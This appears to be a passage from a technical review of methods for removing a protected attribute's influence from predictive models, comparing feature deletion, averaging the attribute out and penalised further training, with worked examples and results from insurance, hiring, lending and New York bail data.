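Sometimes nearly every input correlates with the protected attribute. Lindholm and colleagues describe an insurer with two permitted facts about each customer, X1 and X2, and a protected attribute D. The expected claim equals X1, so D has no effect on risk once X1 is known, and pricing by X1 treats nobody unfairly. Among this insurer's customers, though, D has a correlation of 0.1 with X1 and 0.9 with X2. If the insurer deletes everything that correlates with D, it has no inputs left and must charge everyone the overall mean, which raises the mean squared error from 2 to 3.

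A competitor could keep using X1 if X1 and D were uncorrelated among its customers. Whether a customer pays for their own risk would then depend on who else bought insurance from the same company. European Commission guidelines explicitly allow insurers to use a factor like X1.

Lindholm and colleagues conclude that the insurer could charge only the mean if its prices had to be independent of D, but this holds only if the insurer can delete columns and not combine them. Subtracting one ninth of X2 from X1 gives a quantity that is uncorrelated with D and, under the normal distributions in their example, independent of it. Basing the price on this quantity raises the mean squared error by only about 0.01. However, customers' prices then depend on X2, which has nothing to do with their expected claims.

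Lipton and colleagues show how such a correction can harm the people it should help. In their artificial hiring data, past decisions depended only on work experience, of which women had 5 years on average and men 11. An ordinary model hired women at 26% of the men's rate, with an accuracy of 0.96. The researchers then trained a model to equalise hiring rates, using sex during training but not at prediction. It raised the women's rate to 105% of the men's by favouring long hair, and accuracy fell to 0.74. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years' experience whom the ordinary model had hired, and it hired some long-haired men whom the ordinary model had rejected. This method goes further than deleting sex, but an owner who deletes sex, finds the gap too wide and then requires equal hiring rates faces the same problem.

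### What deletion does on real data

In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), who works at the lender Upstart, measured how much a model's performance fell when one useful proxy was deleted. Sharma flags a feature if some range of its values contains an unusually high share of one group. Education was flagged because, in Californian census records from 2018, people in the category "some other race alone" made up 11.7% of the total but at least 29% of those without a high-school diploma. Deleting education lowered the AUC of an income-prediction model from 0.896 to 0.887.

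AUC fell more in artificial data, where Sharma could control how much a proxy helped the prediction. Deleting a proxy lowered AUC by 0.042 to 0.051 when the proxy was highly predictive and by at most 0.012 when it was not.

Sharma also tried altering the education column before retraining. A small neural network used each person's other features to shift their education value so that no range of values strongly indicated membership in the group. One version avoided about three quarters of the accuracy loss from deleting the column, while the odds of group membership in the most revealing range fell from 3.2 times the average to about 1.5 times. Adding random noise to the column did worse because it destroyed useful information as well as information about race. The neural network method alters one feature at a time and does not remove proxies formed by combinations of features. Sharma did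 not measure whether outcomes became more equal.

Ceccon and colleagues deleted the feature most strongly correlated with the protected attribute. In Adult, with marital status as the protected attribute, this sharply reduced the gaps in both favourable predictions and true-positive rates. The effect on Folktables was barely noticeable. Only Adult had a strong proxy to remove, so the AUC for predicting the protected attribute gives a model's owner some idea in advance of whether deletion will help.

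Even dropping only the protected attribute gave mixed results in tests on real public-sector problems. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, trained models to choose which people or projects should get help from a limited budget. For each model, they compared how many of those in need it found in different groups, and they measured accuracy as the share of its choices that were correct.

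| Problem | Attribute deleted | Effect on fairness | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding for school projects, United States | Poverty level | Improved somewhat | No notable loss |
| Pupils at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | Age relative to school year | Improved somewhat | Moderate loss |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | Median income | None | None |
| Mental health outreach, Kansas | Race | Slightly worse | No notable loss |

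Deleting the feature did not fully remove the disparity in any of the four cases. Lamba and colleagues note that a protected attribute can help a model find patterns that hold only within the disadvantaged group. Without it, the model may apply the majority's pattern to everyone and miss more of the people it should find in the disadvantaged group. This could plausibly explain the result in Kansas, though the experiment did not test it.

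Dropping a feature can also help one protected group and harm another. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, estimated how approval rates would change if the lender switched to a risk model that used race and gender. Approval rates would fall by more than 3 percentage points for Black borrowers and rise by about 1 point for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. They would rise by about 1.5 points for women and fall by about 0.5 points for men.

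These figures, read in reverse, estimate the effect of leaving out race and gender. Under the formula for the retrained model, a model without these attributes assigns the same risk to everyone with the same recorded features. The figures suggest that Black borrowers in the data defaulted more often than others with similar records, and women less often than men. Leaving out race and gender therefore raises approvals for Black borrowers and lowers them for women. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the auditors had to estimate each borrower's race and gender.

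## Training with the feature and averaging it out afterwards

A retrained model partly reconstructs a deleted attribute from its proxies because this reduces its error. The owner can prevent that by leaving the attribute in the training data, so that the model learns its effect separately, and then ignoring each person's actual value when making predictions. To do so, the owner runs the model once for every possible value of the attribute and averages the results:

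averaged-out prediction(x) = Σ over s of P(s) × m(x, s)

Here m(x, s) is the original model's output, and P(s) is the share of the population with attribute s. Suppose 60% of a bank's applicants are men. The bank scores each application once as a man's and once as a woman's, then adds 60% of the first score to 40% of the second, so it does not need to know the applicant's sex.

The formula for the retrained model uses P(s | x) instead of P(s). If 95% of the people with a certain profession and income are women, the retrained model in effect gives the woman's score a weight of 95% for these applicants. Averaging out gives that score a weight of 40% for everyone, so a feature cannot change the prediction by revealing the applicant's sex.

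If the existing model takes the attribute as an input, averaging out the attribute changes none of the model's weights. If the model was trained without it, the attribute's proxies already carry part of its effect, and the owner has to train a new model with the attribute before averaging.

In a linear model, entering the average value of the attribute s for everyone gives the same result as averaging the predictions over its values. This shortcut fails for logistic regression. If a model gives someone a probability of 0.50 with s = 0 and 0.98 with s = 1, and the two values are equally common, the average prediction is 0.74, but entering s = 0.5 gives 0.88.

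### The worked example again

The employer's model was 50 + 10 × skill + 20 × S, and half of the applicants had S = 1. Averaging out gives everyone half of the 20 points:

60 + 10 × skill

The proxy P keeps its weight of zero. The two repairs change applicants' scores as follows:

| S | P | Share of applicants | Change after retraining | Change after averaging out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | −4 | −10 |
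| 1 | 0 | 10% | −16 | −10 |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | +16 | +10 |
| 0 | 0 | 40% | +4 | +10 |

The gap between the groups falls from 20 points to zero, compared with 7.2 after retraining. The gap reaches zero only because skill is unrelated to S. The mean squared error rises by 100, compared with 64 after retraining.

Averaging out the feature preserves every difference between applicants in the same group, while retraining does not. But for 80% of applicants, the averaged-out score is further from the original score than the retrained score is. Editing a model can therefore preserve its original logic better than retraining does, even if it changes most applicants' scores more.

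### The extra cost in accuracy

The increases of 100 and 64 differ by 36, which is also the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions. The retrained model gives 16 or 4 points for P and the averaged-out model gives 10, so their predictions always differ by 6, and 6² = 36.

This follows from a general identity. Let r be the retrained model's prediction for a person and a the averaged-out prediction. The averaged-out model's error is

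Y − a = (Y − r) + (r − a)

Squaring the right-hand side gives the two squares plus the cross term 2(Y − r)(r − a). Among people with the same x, r − a is constant and Y − r averages zero, because r is their mean outcome. The cross term therefore vanishes on average, which leaves

error of averaged-out model = error of retrained model + mean of (r − a)²

where "error" means mean squared error. The identity holds if r really is the mean outcome for every x in the population on which the owner measures the errors. It also holds on the training data for linear models fitted by least squares, even if the true relationship is not linear. It does not hold for AUC or the share of correct decisions. With few records, the retrained model may be far enough from the true means for averaging out to do better.

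The derivation holds for any prediction a that uses only x, so no edit that ignores the attribute can have a lower squared error than an ideal retrained model on the same labels. But if those labels record biased decisions, part of the retrained model's advantage comes from reproducing the bias more accurately.

For linear models, we can calculate both costs in advance. Let c be the attribute's weight in the original model and R² the share of the attribute's variance that the other features explain:

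cost of retraining without the attribute = c² × Var(s) × (1 − R²)

cost of averaging it out = c² × Var(s)

In the worked example, c is 20, Var(s) is 0.25 and R² is 0.36, so retraining increases the error by 64 and averaging out increases it by 100. If P matched S for 95% of people, retraining would add only 19, but averaging out would still add 100. Averaging out therefore adds the most error, relative to retraining, when proxies are strongest, which is also when retraining removes the least of the attribute's influence.

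### From job-search help to insurance prices

The method comes from economics. Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed it in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* for cases where the law prohibits using a characteristic such as race and people dispute the use of features that correlate with it, such as postcodes. They illustrated it with data from an American system that predicts which newly unemployed people are likely to need help finding work. They concluded that the method eliminates proxy effects and predicts better than banning the disputed features.

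Actuaries later developed the same idea for insurance. *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) calls the result the discrimination-free price and cites Pope and Sydnor as a forerunner. An insurer can compute it from any type of pricing model without first finding the proxies.

Training with the protected attribute and averaging it out afterwards also solves the problem of the insurer that had no inputs left after deleting X1 and X2. The attribute has no weight in the model, so averaging it out loses no accuracy, and the price stays equal to X1, the expected claim.

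Lindholm and colleagues show that this price nevertheless fails three common tests of group fairness. It fails demographic parity because average prices differ between groups, and it also fails equalized odds. The third test, predictive parity, requires people who pay the same price to have the same distribution of claims whatever their group. The price fails this test because X2 affects how widely claims vary and is related to the protected attribute. Lindholm and colleagues consider the price uncontroversial and question whether the three tests suit insurance.

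#### Choosing the weights

An insurer that averages out an attribute s may collect too little money. Suppose the expected claim is 300 for customers with both x = 1 and s = 1, and 100 for everyone else. Half of the customers have x = 1, half have s = 1, and the two values match for 80% of customers. Then 40% of customers have an expected claim of 300, and the average claim is 180. The averaged-out price is 200 for customers with x = 1 and 100 for the rest, so the insurer collects 150 on average.

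The shortfall arises because the formula treats x and s as unrelated, although they occur together unusually often. It cannot arise if the effects of x and s add up, as in the employer's model. Lindholm and colleagues allow the insurer to replace P(s) with other weights, for example to make total prices match total claims. Here, a weight of 0.8 on s = 1 would make the totals match and raise the price for x = 1 to 260.

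Some methods instead score everyone as a member of one reference group. If the employer scored everyone as S = 0, the mean squared error would rise by 200 instead of 100, because every score would be 10 points lower than under averaging. The ranking of applicants would stay the same, so the choice affects a price or a decision based on a fixed cut-off, but not who is in the top ten. Grabowicz and colleagues prove a similar result for a linear model in which the attribute affects some of the features. In that model, using the average value of the attribute gives an error at least as low as using any fixed reference value.

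Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, instead make the smallest adjustment to the probabilities of different losses that stops a small proportional change in the protected attribute from affecting the price. Their method covers prices that add a margin for bad years to the expected claim. When no single adjustment works for several protected attributes, they find one for each attribute and combine them.

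They also require the expected loss given the permitted features to stay the same, so that customers do not subsidise one another. But this expected loss is E[Y | x], which is what the retrained model predicts. If an insurer charges only the expected claim, their method therefore appears to keep the proxy effect that averaging out removes. Miao and Pesenti describe other recent work, including a causal analysis of indirect discrimination by Côté and colleagues (2025) and a measure of proxy discrimination by Lindholm's team (2026).

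### What happens to the other features

Grabowicz and colleagues arrived at the same formula by asking how to remove an attribute's influence while preserving that of everything else. They call the result the marginal interventional mixture. They measure the influence of the remaining features by changing them from x to x′ and averaging the change in the output over all values of the attribute:

Σ over s of P(s) × [m(x, s) − m(x′, s)]

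The mixture preserves this quantity exactly for every x and x′, as subtracting its prediction for x′ from its prediction for x shows. Grabowicz and colleagues also prove that, for smooth models, no other weights better preserve the combined SHAP attribution of the remaining features.

The guarantee applies to an average over groups. If the groups were equally large, and a point of skill added 10 to the score for applicants with S = 0 and 14 for those with S = 1, the averaged-out model would add 12 for everyone. It would use the same logic for both groups, but that logic would differ from the original for each of them.

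To test the method, the researchers generated artificial data in which two features and a protected attribute had equal weight in the outcome. They raised the correlation between the first feature and the attribute from 0 towards 1, repeating each test on 30 samples. When they deleted the attribute and retrained, the first feature's influence grew with the correlation. Averaging the attribute out kept that influence close to its level in the full model and left a smaller gap in favourable predictions than deletion did.

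They then compared averaging out with methods that equalise outcomes, using logistic regression throughout:

| Data set | Protected attribute | Two features most correlated with it | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (re-offending) | Race | Age, prior offences | 30 |
| German (credit) | Sex | Age, number of dependants | 30 |
| Adult (census) | Sex | Being a husband, having a spouse in the armed forces | 10 |

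The COMPAS experiment left out 500 African-American defendants who had not re-offended, to make the racial bias in the data stronger. On all three data sets, averaging out the protected attribute removed its influence and preserved that of the two correlated features. Most of the other methods produced smaller gaps in favourable predictions, but they either used the protected attribute or changed the influence of at least one correlated feature, and were significantly less accurate.

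One artificial test shows how that change in influence can happen. The outcome depended on the second feature but not the first, and the second feature had a correlation of 0.5 with the attribute. A method that enforced equal approval rates gave the first feature more influence as its correlation with the attribute rose. The model could use the first feature to offset the group difference, which let it rely more on the second feature and still satisfy the constraint.

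The comparison somewhat favours averaging out, because the researchers judged the methods mainly by the property that averaging out preserves. An owner who mainly wants equal approval rates would rank the methods differently.

### Bail decisions in New York

Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, tested averaging out on a much larger set of real decisions. They used 264,379 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a Black or white man was released before trial. About 76% of the defendants were Black, and 15% missed a court date. They predicted who would miss a court date from age, current charges, criminal record, earlier missed dates and the average income of the county of arrest.

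They fitted a linear model with race, a second without it, and a third that averaged race out using Pope and Sydnor's method. They trained a fourth on white defendants only and applied it to all defendants.

Yang and Dobbie's model with race predicted that Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss court than otherwise similar white defendants. When they deleted race, the other weights changed to compensate. A drink-driving charge, which 12% of white and 4% of Black defendants faced, lowered the predicted risk by 6.4 points in the model with race and by 7.2 points in the model without it. Training with race and averaging it out afterwards kept the figure at 6.4 points.

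They then simulated releasing the 50%, 70% or 90% of defendants with the lowest predicted risk:

| Model | Black share of those released (50% / 70% / 90%) | Share of those released who miss court (50% / 70% / 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Race included | 63.6% / 69.0% / 73.8% | 8.35% / 10.13% / 12.58% |
| Race deleted | 69.5% / 71.8% / 74.3% | 8.38% / 10.20% / 12.61% |
| Race averaged out | 70.4% / 72.2% / 74.3% | 8.40% / 10.23% / 12.60% |
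| Trained on white defendants only | 70.3% / 71.8% / 74.5% | 8.42% / 10.29% / 12.90% |

With half of the defendants released, deleting race raised the Black share of those released by 5.9 points, and averaging out added another 0.9. In this sample, the additional 0.9 points means releasing about 1,200 more Black defendants and 1,200 fewer white ones, out of about 132,000 released. The share who miss court rises by 0.02 points, or about 26 people.

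The difference between deletion and averaging out is small because the other features are weak proxies for race. They explain only 8.5% of its variation, so by the formulas above, averaging race out should add only about 9% more squared error than deleting it does. These results are weak evidence about data such as Adult, where the other features nearly determine a person's sex.

Training only on white defendants effectively scores everyone as white, but also lets the weights of the other features differ by race. Those weights differed considerably. A property charge lowered the predicted risk by 1.3 points in the model of all defendants but raised it by 2.6 points in the white-only model. For predictions of new arrests rather than missed court dates, with half of the defendants released, the white-only model raised the Black share of those released from 66.0% to 68.0%, compared with 66.8%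 for averaging out. But for missed court dates, it was the least accurate of the four models at every release rate in the table.

All these figures come from defendants whom judges released. In the law-review version of *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), Yang and Dobbie caution that this selection may bias the relationship between the features and the outcome. Detained defendants with the same recorded features might have behaved differently.

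### Compared with deleting the proxies as well

Some lawyers and officials want a model's owner to delete race and everything correlated with it. On these data, averaging race out is clearly better. Yang and Dobbie could not test the deletion because it would have left them with no features. With no features, a court would have to release people at random and could expect about 15% of them to miss court, compared with 8.4% if it averaged race out and released the safest half.

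It usually is, because a proxy tends to carry useful information of its own. But there are exceptions. Suppose

y = 2p − 2s

where the proxy p and the attribute s both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Averaging out s leaves the prediction 2p. The error is then 2s, and its mean square is 4. Deleting both features leaves the prediction 0, with a mean squared error equal to the variance of y:

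4 + 4 − 2 × 2 × 2 × 0.9 = 0.8

Averaging out s after training gives five times the error of deleting both features. Deleting only s and retraining gives the prediction 0.2p and an error of 0.76, slightly lower than with both deleted.

The two terms in y nearly cancel, and averaging out the feature removes one of them and leaves the other unchanged. This can happen when doctors have to interpret a measurement differently for different groups. Women normally have less haemoglobin than men, so a reading suggests anaemia only if it is low for the patient's sex. A model that averages out sex compares everyone with the same level, so it will wrongly flag some healthy women and miss some anaemic men.

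Averaging out also makes the gap between groups worse in this example. The average outcome falls by 0.2 for each unit of s, but the average prediction rises by 1.8.

For one proxy with weight b, an attribute with weight c, variances of 1 and a positive correlation r, averaging out the attribute adds c² to the mean squared error, while deleting both features adds b² + c² + 2bcr. Averaging out adds less error whenever b and c have the same sign. If their signs differ, it adds less only if |b| exceeds 2r|c|. In the example, b is 2 and would have to exceed 3.6. An owner can check this by reading the two weights from the full model.

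### When the attribute is missing or wrong

The owner needs the attribute in the training data, but many owners do not have it for everyone. Training only on the customers who disclosed it wastes the other records. Lindholm and colleagues instead built a neural network that takes only the permitted features as inputs and produces one price for each value of the attribute, which the insurer then averages. The same network also learns to predict the attribute where it is missing, so every customer's claims contribute to training. On artificial data, this network was about as accurate as an ordinary one when the attribute was complete. When much of the attribute was missing, it did far better than a network trained only on the complete records.

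Errors in the attribute are a more serious problem because they bring the proxy effect back. Suppose the employer's records of S are wrong for 20% of applicants, and the errors are unrelated to P. The records and P then predict the true S equally well, so a model trained on both gives each a weight of about 8.8 points. Averaging out the recorded attribute leaves P's weight at 8.8 points, not much less than the 12 it would have gained if the employer had deleted S.

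*Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) presents a correction for errors of this kind, including errors added deliberately to protect privacy. A trusted third party holds the noisy attribute, and the insurer sends it the customers' permitted features and claims. The third party trains a separate pricing function for each group, corrects for the noise and returns the averaged price. The insurer never sees anyone's attribute. The method works whether or not the third party knows the error rate, as long as it knows how the errors arise.

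### People who hardly exist in the data

To average out sex on Adult, the owner needs the model's prediction for a woman whose record says "husband". Almost no such people exist, so the prediction depends on how the model extrapolates. Lindholm and colleagues point out that estimates are less certain where data are sparse, and that their definition of a discrimination-free price does not account for this uncertainty.

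The worked example shows how much the result can depend on the extrapolation. If P matched S for everyone, the training data could not determine how to divide the 20 points between them. After averaging, the gap would be 0 if the model gave all the points to S, 10 if it split them evenly, and the full 20 if it gave them all to P. All three models would have the same accuracy before averaging, so the owner could not tell from accuracy which one they had. Before relying on the result, the owner should count how many people have each combination of the attribute and its strongest proxies.

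### Bias in the labels and in the other features

Whether averaging out race removes bias from the labels depends on how the bias arose. If loan officers charged non-White applicants a higher rate than White applicants with the same finances, the model learns an effect of race, and averaging out spreads that effect across all applicants. But averaging out race doesn't remove the bias if the officers penalised certain postcodes because of who lived there, since the model learns that bias as an effect of postcode.

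Averaging out a feature can help even when the labels are very biased. In the most extreme version of Adult that Ceccon and colleagues built, no woman in the training data had a high income. A flexible model with sex as an input would learn to give every woman a probability of zero. Since about two thirds of the records are men's, averaging out sex would give everyone two thirds of the probability that the model gives a man with the same other features. This would rank people as the men's labels imply, without the bias against women. But the owner would have to lower the cut-off, because a person would reach 50% only if the model gave a man with the same other features at least 75%.

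Averaging out a feature leaves the groups' differences in other features in place. In Yang and Dobbie's invented example of 100 defendants, Black defendants more often have a criminal record. With race in the model, the groups' average predicted risks are about 60 percentage points apart. Deleting race reduces the gap to 35 points, and averaging it out reduces the gap to 27. Those 27 points all come from the difference in criminal records. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the remaining gap reflects policing. Yang and Dobbie know of no systematic way to correct such records and recommend looking for features without this problem. Training only on white defendants doesn't solve it either, because the model still treats a Black defendant's record as though the police had treated both groups alike.

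Grabowicz and colleagues propose repairing a biased feature before using it. Suppose an applicant's salary reflects both skill and race. The bank first builds a model of salary, averages race out of it, and uses the corrected salary in the loan model, from which it then averages out race as well. If the salary model relies only on recorded skills, it loses everything else that made the person's salary higher or lower than expected. A more accurate version starts from the actual salary and subtracts only the part due to race:

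corrected salary = actual salary − (effect of race) × (person's race − average race)

Unlike ordinary averaging out, this version uses the applicant's own race at the time of the decision. It also requires the bank to know how much of the salary difference was caused by race, and the bank's loan records may not be enough to estimate that.

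## Further training that suppresses flagged features, compared with retraining on nine datasets

Averaging out handles a protected attribute without changing the model's weights. If the flagged features also include proxies, the model's owner can instead change the weights by training the existing network a little longer with a penalty on its use of those features. Wang and colleagues compared this edit with deleting the flagged features and retraining, using the nine data sets on which they had tried their test for unfair features. Retraining reduced accuracy less on average and took less time. They argue for editing on the grounds that the edited model stays closer to the original, but they offer little evidence for this.

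### How the edit works

The original models were small neural networks with a hidden layer of 32 nodes, or 64 for German and KDD, which have more features. Wang and colleagues trained each for 300 iterations to minimise cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for predicted probabilities. Each person adds −log(q) to it, where q is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so confident mistakes increase it the most.

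The edit starts from the trained weights and repeats these steps 200 times:

1. Compute the cross-entropy L of the current predictions on the training data.
2. For each person and each flagged feature, compute the gradient of L with respect to that feature, which is how fast the error would change if the feature's value changed slightly.
3. Average the sizes of these gradients over all people, then add up the averages for the flagged features. This gives the penalty ζ.
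4. Adjust all the network's weights a little in the direction that reduces L + α × ζ.

Written out, with m people in the training data, the edit minimises

L + α × Σ over flagged features k of [ (1/m) × Σ over people i of |∂L/∂x(i, k)| ]

If a flagged feature doesn't affect the network's output, the gradient is zero for everyone and the feature adds nothing to the penalty. The number α sets the weight of the penalty relative to the prediction error.

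Wang and colleagues tried eight values of α between 0.1 and 100. With small values, accuracy hardly fell, but the penalty stayed large, so the network was still relying on the flagged features. With large values, accuracy fell sharply. Results were stable between 10 and 20, and they used 15 for every data set. Unlike deleting a feature, this method lets an owner reduce the feature's influence without removing it, by choosing a lower α.

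The method adapts work by Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), who found in *You shouldn't trust me* that a similar penalty could make explanation methods rate a protected attribute as unimportant while disparities between groups remained. Wang and colleagues respond that proxies must be suppressed too, so they penalise every flagged feature.

### What the penalty controls

The penalty does not measure a feature's influence directly. By the chain rule, the gradient for one person is

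|∂L/∂x| = |p − y| × |∂z/∂x|

where p is the predicted probability, y is the label (0 or 1) and z is the score that the network converts into p. The second factor is the feature's influence on the score, and the first is the size of the prediction error. Suppose sex affects the scores of two borrowers equally, and both repaid. If the model gave one a 95% chance of repaying and the other 40%, the first counts with a factor of 0.05 and the second with 0.60, twelve times as much. The edit therefore works hardest on people about whom the model is unsure or wrong. That is reasonable for a lender, since a feature is most likely to change a decision when the prediction is close to the cut-off.

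But a model that fits its training data perfectly incurs no penalty. The employer's model from the worked example, 50 + 10 × skill + 20 × S, reproduces the recorded scores exactly. With squared error as the loss, every gradient is zero, so further training would not change the 20 points for S. Wang and colleagues' networks made many errors, so the penalty took effect, but it would probably have little effect on a network that has memorised its training data.

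The penalty also measures slopes only at recorded values, which matters for features such as sex that take just two. Suppose the data code sex as s = −1 or s = 1, and the network computes

max(0, s + 0.5) − max(0, s − 0.5)

This equals 0 at s = −1 and 1 at s = 1, but its slope is zero at both points, so a network could treat men and women differently in this way without a penalty. SHAP would reveal the difference because it compares the outputs at the recorded values. Wang and colleagues' results on a SHAP-based test improved after the edit, so this probably was not a major problem for them, but an owner should run such a test as well as checking that the penalty falls.

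Most importantly for faithfulness, the formula does not include the original model. Wang and colleagues want the edited model's predictions to stay close to the original's, but cross-entropy measures how well the predictions fit the labels. As the edit suppresses one feature, further training on those labels strengthens any unflagged proxies for it, just as retraining does.

Suppose the employer's recorded scores also contained random errors, so that the penalty took effect, and the employer flagged only S. With a large enough α, the weight on S would fall to zero and the weight on the proxy P would rise from 0 to 12, as in the retrained model. Replacing the labels with the original model's predictions would not prevent this, because P helps to predict those too. Averaging out S, by contrast, keeps P's weight at zero. So for a linear model, further training with the penalty, run to convergence,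 preserves no more of the original model than retraining does. If an edited network stays closer to the original, it is because training started from the original weights and did not move far from them.

### Accuracy on the nine data sets

Wang and colleagues repeated both repairs ten times with different random seeds, testing each time on the fifth of the records that they had kept out of training. The losses are in percentage points:

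| Data set | Original accuracy | Loss after retraining | Loss after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census) | 85.1% | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Dutch (census) | 83.7% | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| LSAT (law students) | 89.9% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| COMPAS (re-offending) | 68.1% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| German (credit) | 79.7% | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| KDD (census) | 94.0% | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Bank (marketing) | 86.2% | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Default (credit cards) | 79.7% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
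| Artificial | 83.1% | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| Mean, as published | 83.3% | 0.8 | 1.8 |

On the eight real data sets alone, retraining lost about 0.6 points on average and editing lost about 1.3. Editing never lost less than retraining, and the two lost the same amount on LSAT and Default.

Judging by how much the results varied between runs, the gap between the two repairs is too large to be chance on Adult, Dutch, KDD, Bank and the artificial data. It could be chance on German, where the test set has only 200 people, so a gap of 1.3 points amounts to two or three of them. The 0.2-point gap on COMPAS is much smaller than the variation between runs.

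A repair can also lose no accuracy because the original model was barely better than always predicting the more common outcome. According to *Reranking individuals* (2024), 88.97% of the law students in LSAT passed the bar exam, so predicting a pass for everybody would be 89.0% accurate. The original network was 89.9% accurate. On Adult, where 23.93% of people have a high income, predicting a low income for everybody gives 76.1%, and the network adds 9.0 points. Retraining loses 0.2 of those points and editing loses 1.1, about an eighth of the gain. COMPAS is better evidence than LSAT that a repair can lose little accuracy. The class ratio in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) implies that always predicting the more common outcome would be about 54.5% accurate on COMPAS. The original network was 13.6 points better than that, and both repairs kept nearly all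 of the gain.

The gap between editing and retraining seems to grow with the number of features the test flagged. On Default, Bank, COMPAS and LSAT, it flagged 1.5 features or fewer on average, and editing lost between 0 and 0.7 points more than retraining. On the other five data sets, it flagged two or more, and editing lost between 0.9 and 3.5 points more. One possible reason is that the penalty adds up over the flagged features, so the same α of 15 has a larger effect when there are more of them. Another is that more flagged features contain more useful information, which makes the network harder to adjust. Nine data sets are too few to separate these explanations.

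### Time

Retraining took 3.48 seconds on average, and editing took 24.97 seconds. An earlier version of the paper listed needing fewer resources as a reason to prefer editing. The published version reports these times and no longer makes that argument.

| Data set | Records | Retraining | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,000 | 1.76 s | 1.51 s |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 1.15 s | 1.31 s |
| Adult | 48,842 | 3.76 s | 30.11 s |
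| KDD | 284,556 | 9.70 s | 89.73 s |

The edit uses fewer iterations, but each one takes longer because it requires computing the gradients for every person and then how those gradients change with each weight. Some of the extra time may be due to how the program was written. In *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, the same researchers trained similar networks with another gradient-based penalty, which only roughly doubled the average training time, from 4.16 to 8.60 seconds.

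Neither time matters much to an owner with a model this small, since the test for unfair features usually takes far longer. We also can't infer much from these times about large models. Training a large model from scratch can take weeks, and a few hundred further iterations would take a small fraction of that time.

### Fairness after each repair

Wang and colleagues report the fairness results in bar charts and text. After retraining, the procedural fairness score (the p-value from their test, where 0.05 or less counts as unfair) reached or approached 1.0 on Dutch, COMPAS, KDD, Bank, Default and the artificial data. Outcome gaps also shrank considerably, falling below the 0.10 threshold on many of the datasets. After editing, procedural fairness improved significantly, and outcomes became fairer "to some extent".

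Retraining seems to have done at least as well as editing on fairness while losing less accuracy. A stricter penalty might have made the edited models fairer, but it would also have reduced their accuracy further.

The list of data sets on which retraining brought the score close to 1.0 does not include Adult, LSAT or German. German is probably missing because it has too few close pairs. On Adult, the retrained network could still use marital status and occupation, which reveal a good deal about a person's sex.

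The COMPAS and LSAT results need particular care, because the original networks were unfair as a result of training that rewarded unequal outcomes. Without that reward, LSAT networks passed the test, with an average score of 0.422, as did COMPAS networks. The edit minimises plain cross-entropy plus the penalty, so it drops the reward. Some of the improvement may come from this change, and suppressing race may have contributed less than it seems. The comparison does not include the control needed to separate the two effects, which is continued training with neither the reward nor the penalty.

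On German, KDD, Bank and Default, the resampling that added the bias made the protected attribute more useful for predicting the labels than it was in the original records. Removing the attribute therefore probably lowers accuracy more than it would on the original data, and part of the drop occurs only because the model can no longer reproduce the added bias.

Adult and Dutch are the only real data sets on which the researchers altered neither the data nor the loss. Retraining lost less accuracy on both, by 0.9 and 1.3 points respectively. These two comparisons should count for more than the average over all nine data sets, but both use census data and networks with only a few hundred weights.

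### Why editing need not cost more accuracy

Wang and colleagues' formula implies that editing is not inherently less accurate than retraining, although they do not discuss this.

Take the retrained network and put the deleted features back as inputs with a weight of zero. Its predictions stay the same, and it is now a network of the same size as the original, so the edit could in principle have arrived at it. Because it ignores the flagged features, its penalty is zero. If the edit found the network with the lowest possible total loss, then

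L(edited) ≤ L(edited) + α × ζ(edited) ≤ L(retrained) + α × 0 = L(retrained)

The first step holds because the penalty is never negative, and the second because no network of this size has a lower total than the edited one. A perfectly optimised edit would therefore fit the training data at least as well as retraining, for any α.

The accuracy gap must then have another cause. The edit may not have found the best available network. The edited network may fit the training data as well as the retrained one but do worse on new people. Or the edited network may have lower cross-entropy but get more decisions wrong, because accuracy depends only on which side of the cut-off each prediction falls. The choice of α can matter only in these ways, for example by making the best network harder to find.

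#### Evidence that the edit stopped short

The collapse in accuracy at large values of α points to the first explanation. The retrained network's total loss is the same for every α, so a perfectly optimised edit would fit the training data at least as well as the retrained network, even with α at 100. The edited network could still overfit, but overfitting is unlikely to cause a collapse in networks this small.

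The artificial data give stronger evidence, because Wang and colleagues published how they made them. Each person's label is 1 if

−0.2 + 1.5 × x1 + 0.5 × x2 + 0.5 × attribute + 0.5 × proxy + noise

is above zero. The features x1 and x2 and the noise are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. From this we can calculate the best accuracy that any model could reach. It is about 83% with all four features and about 81% without the attribute and the proxy. The original network reached 83.1% and the retrained one 81.1%, so both were about as accurate as possible.

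The edited network reached only 77.6% accuracy. Ignoring the two flagged features made a loss of about two points unavoidable, and the method caused the other 3.5 points. Here too, overfitting is unlikely to have caused the extra loss, because a network of the same kind, trained on the same 8,000 people with the two features removed, reached the highest accuracy possible without them.

Wang and colleagues say that the edit converges within 200 iterations. The result may still not be the best one, because a neural network's training can settle at many different sets of weights, and a penalty that starts at full strength may push the network towards a poor set. An owner could try raising α gradually, or choosing it separately for each data set using held-out records. The published comparison used one value of α throughout, so a carefully tuned edit would probably produce a smaller gap than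 the one reported.

#### The penalty or the starting point

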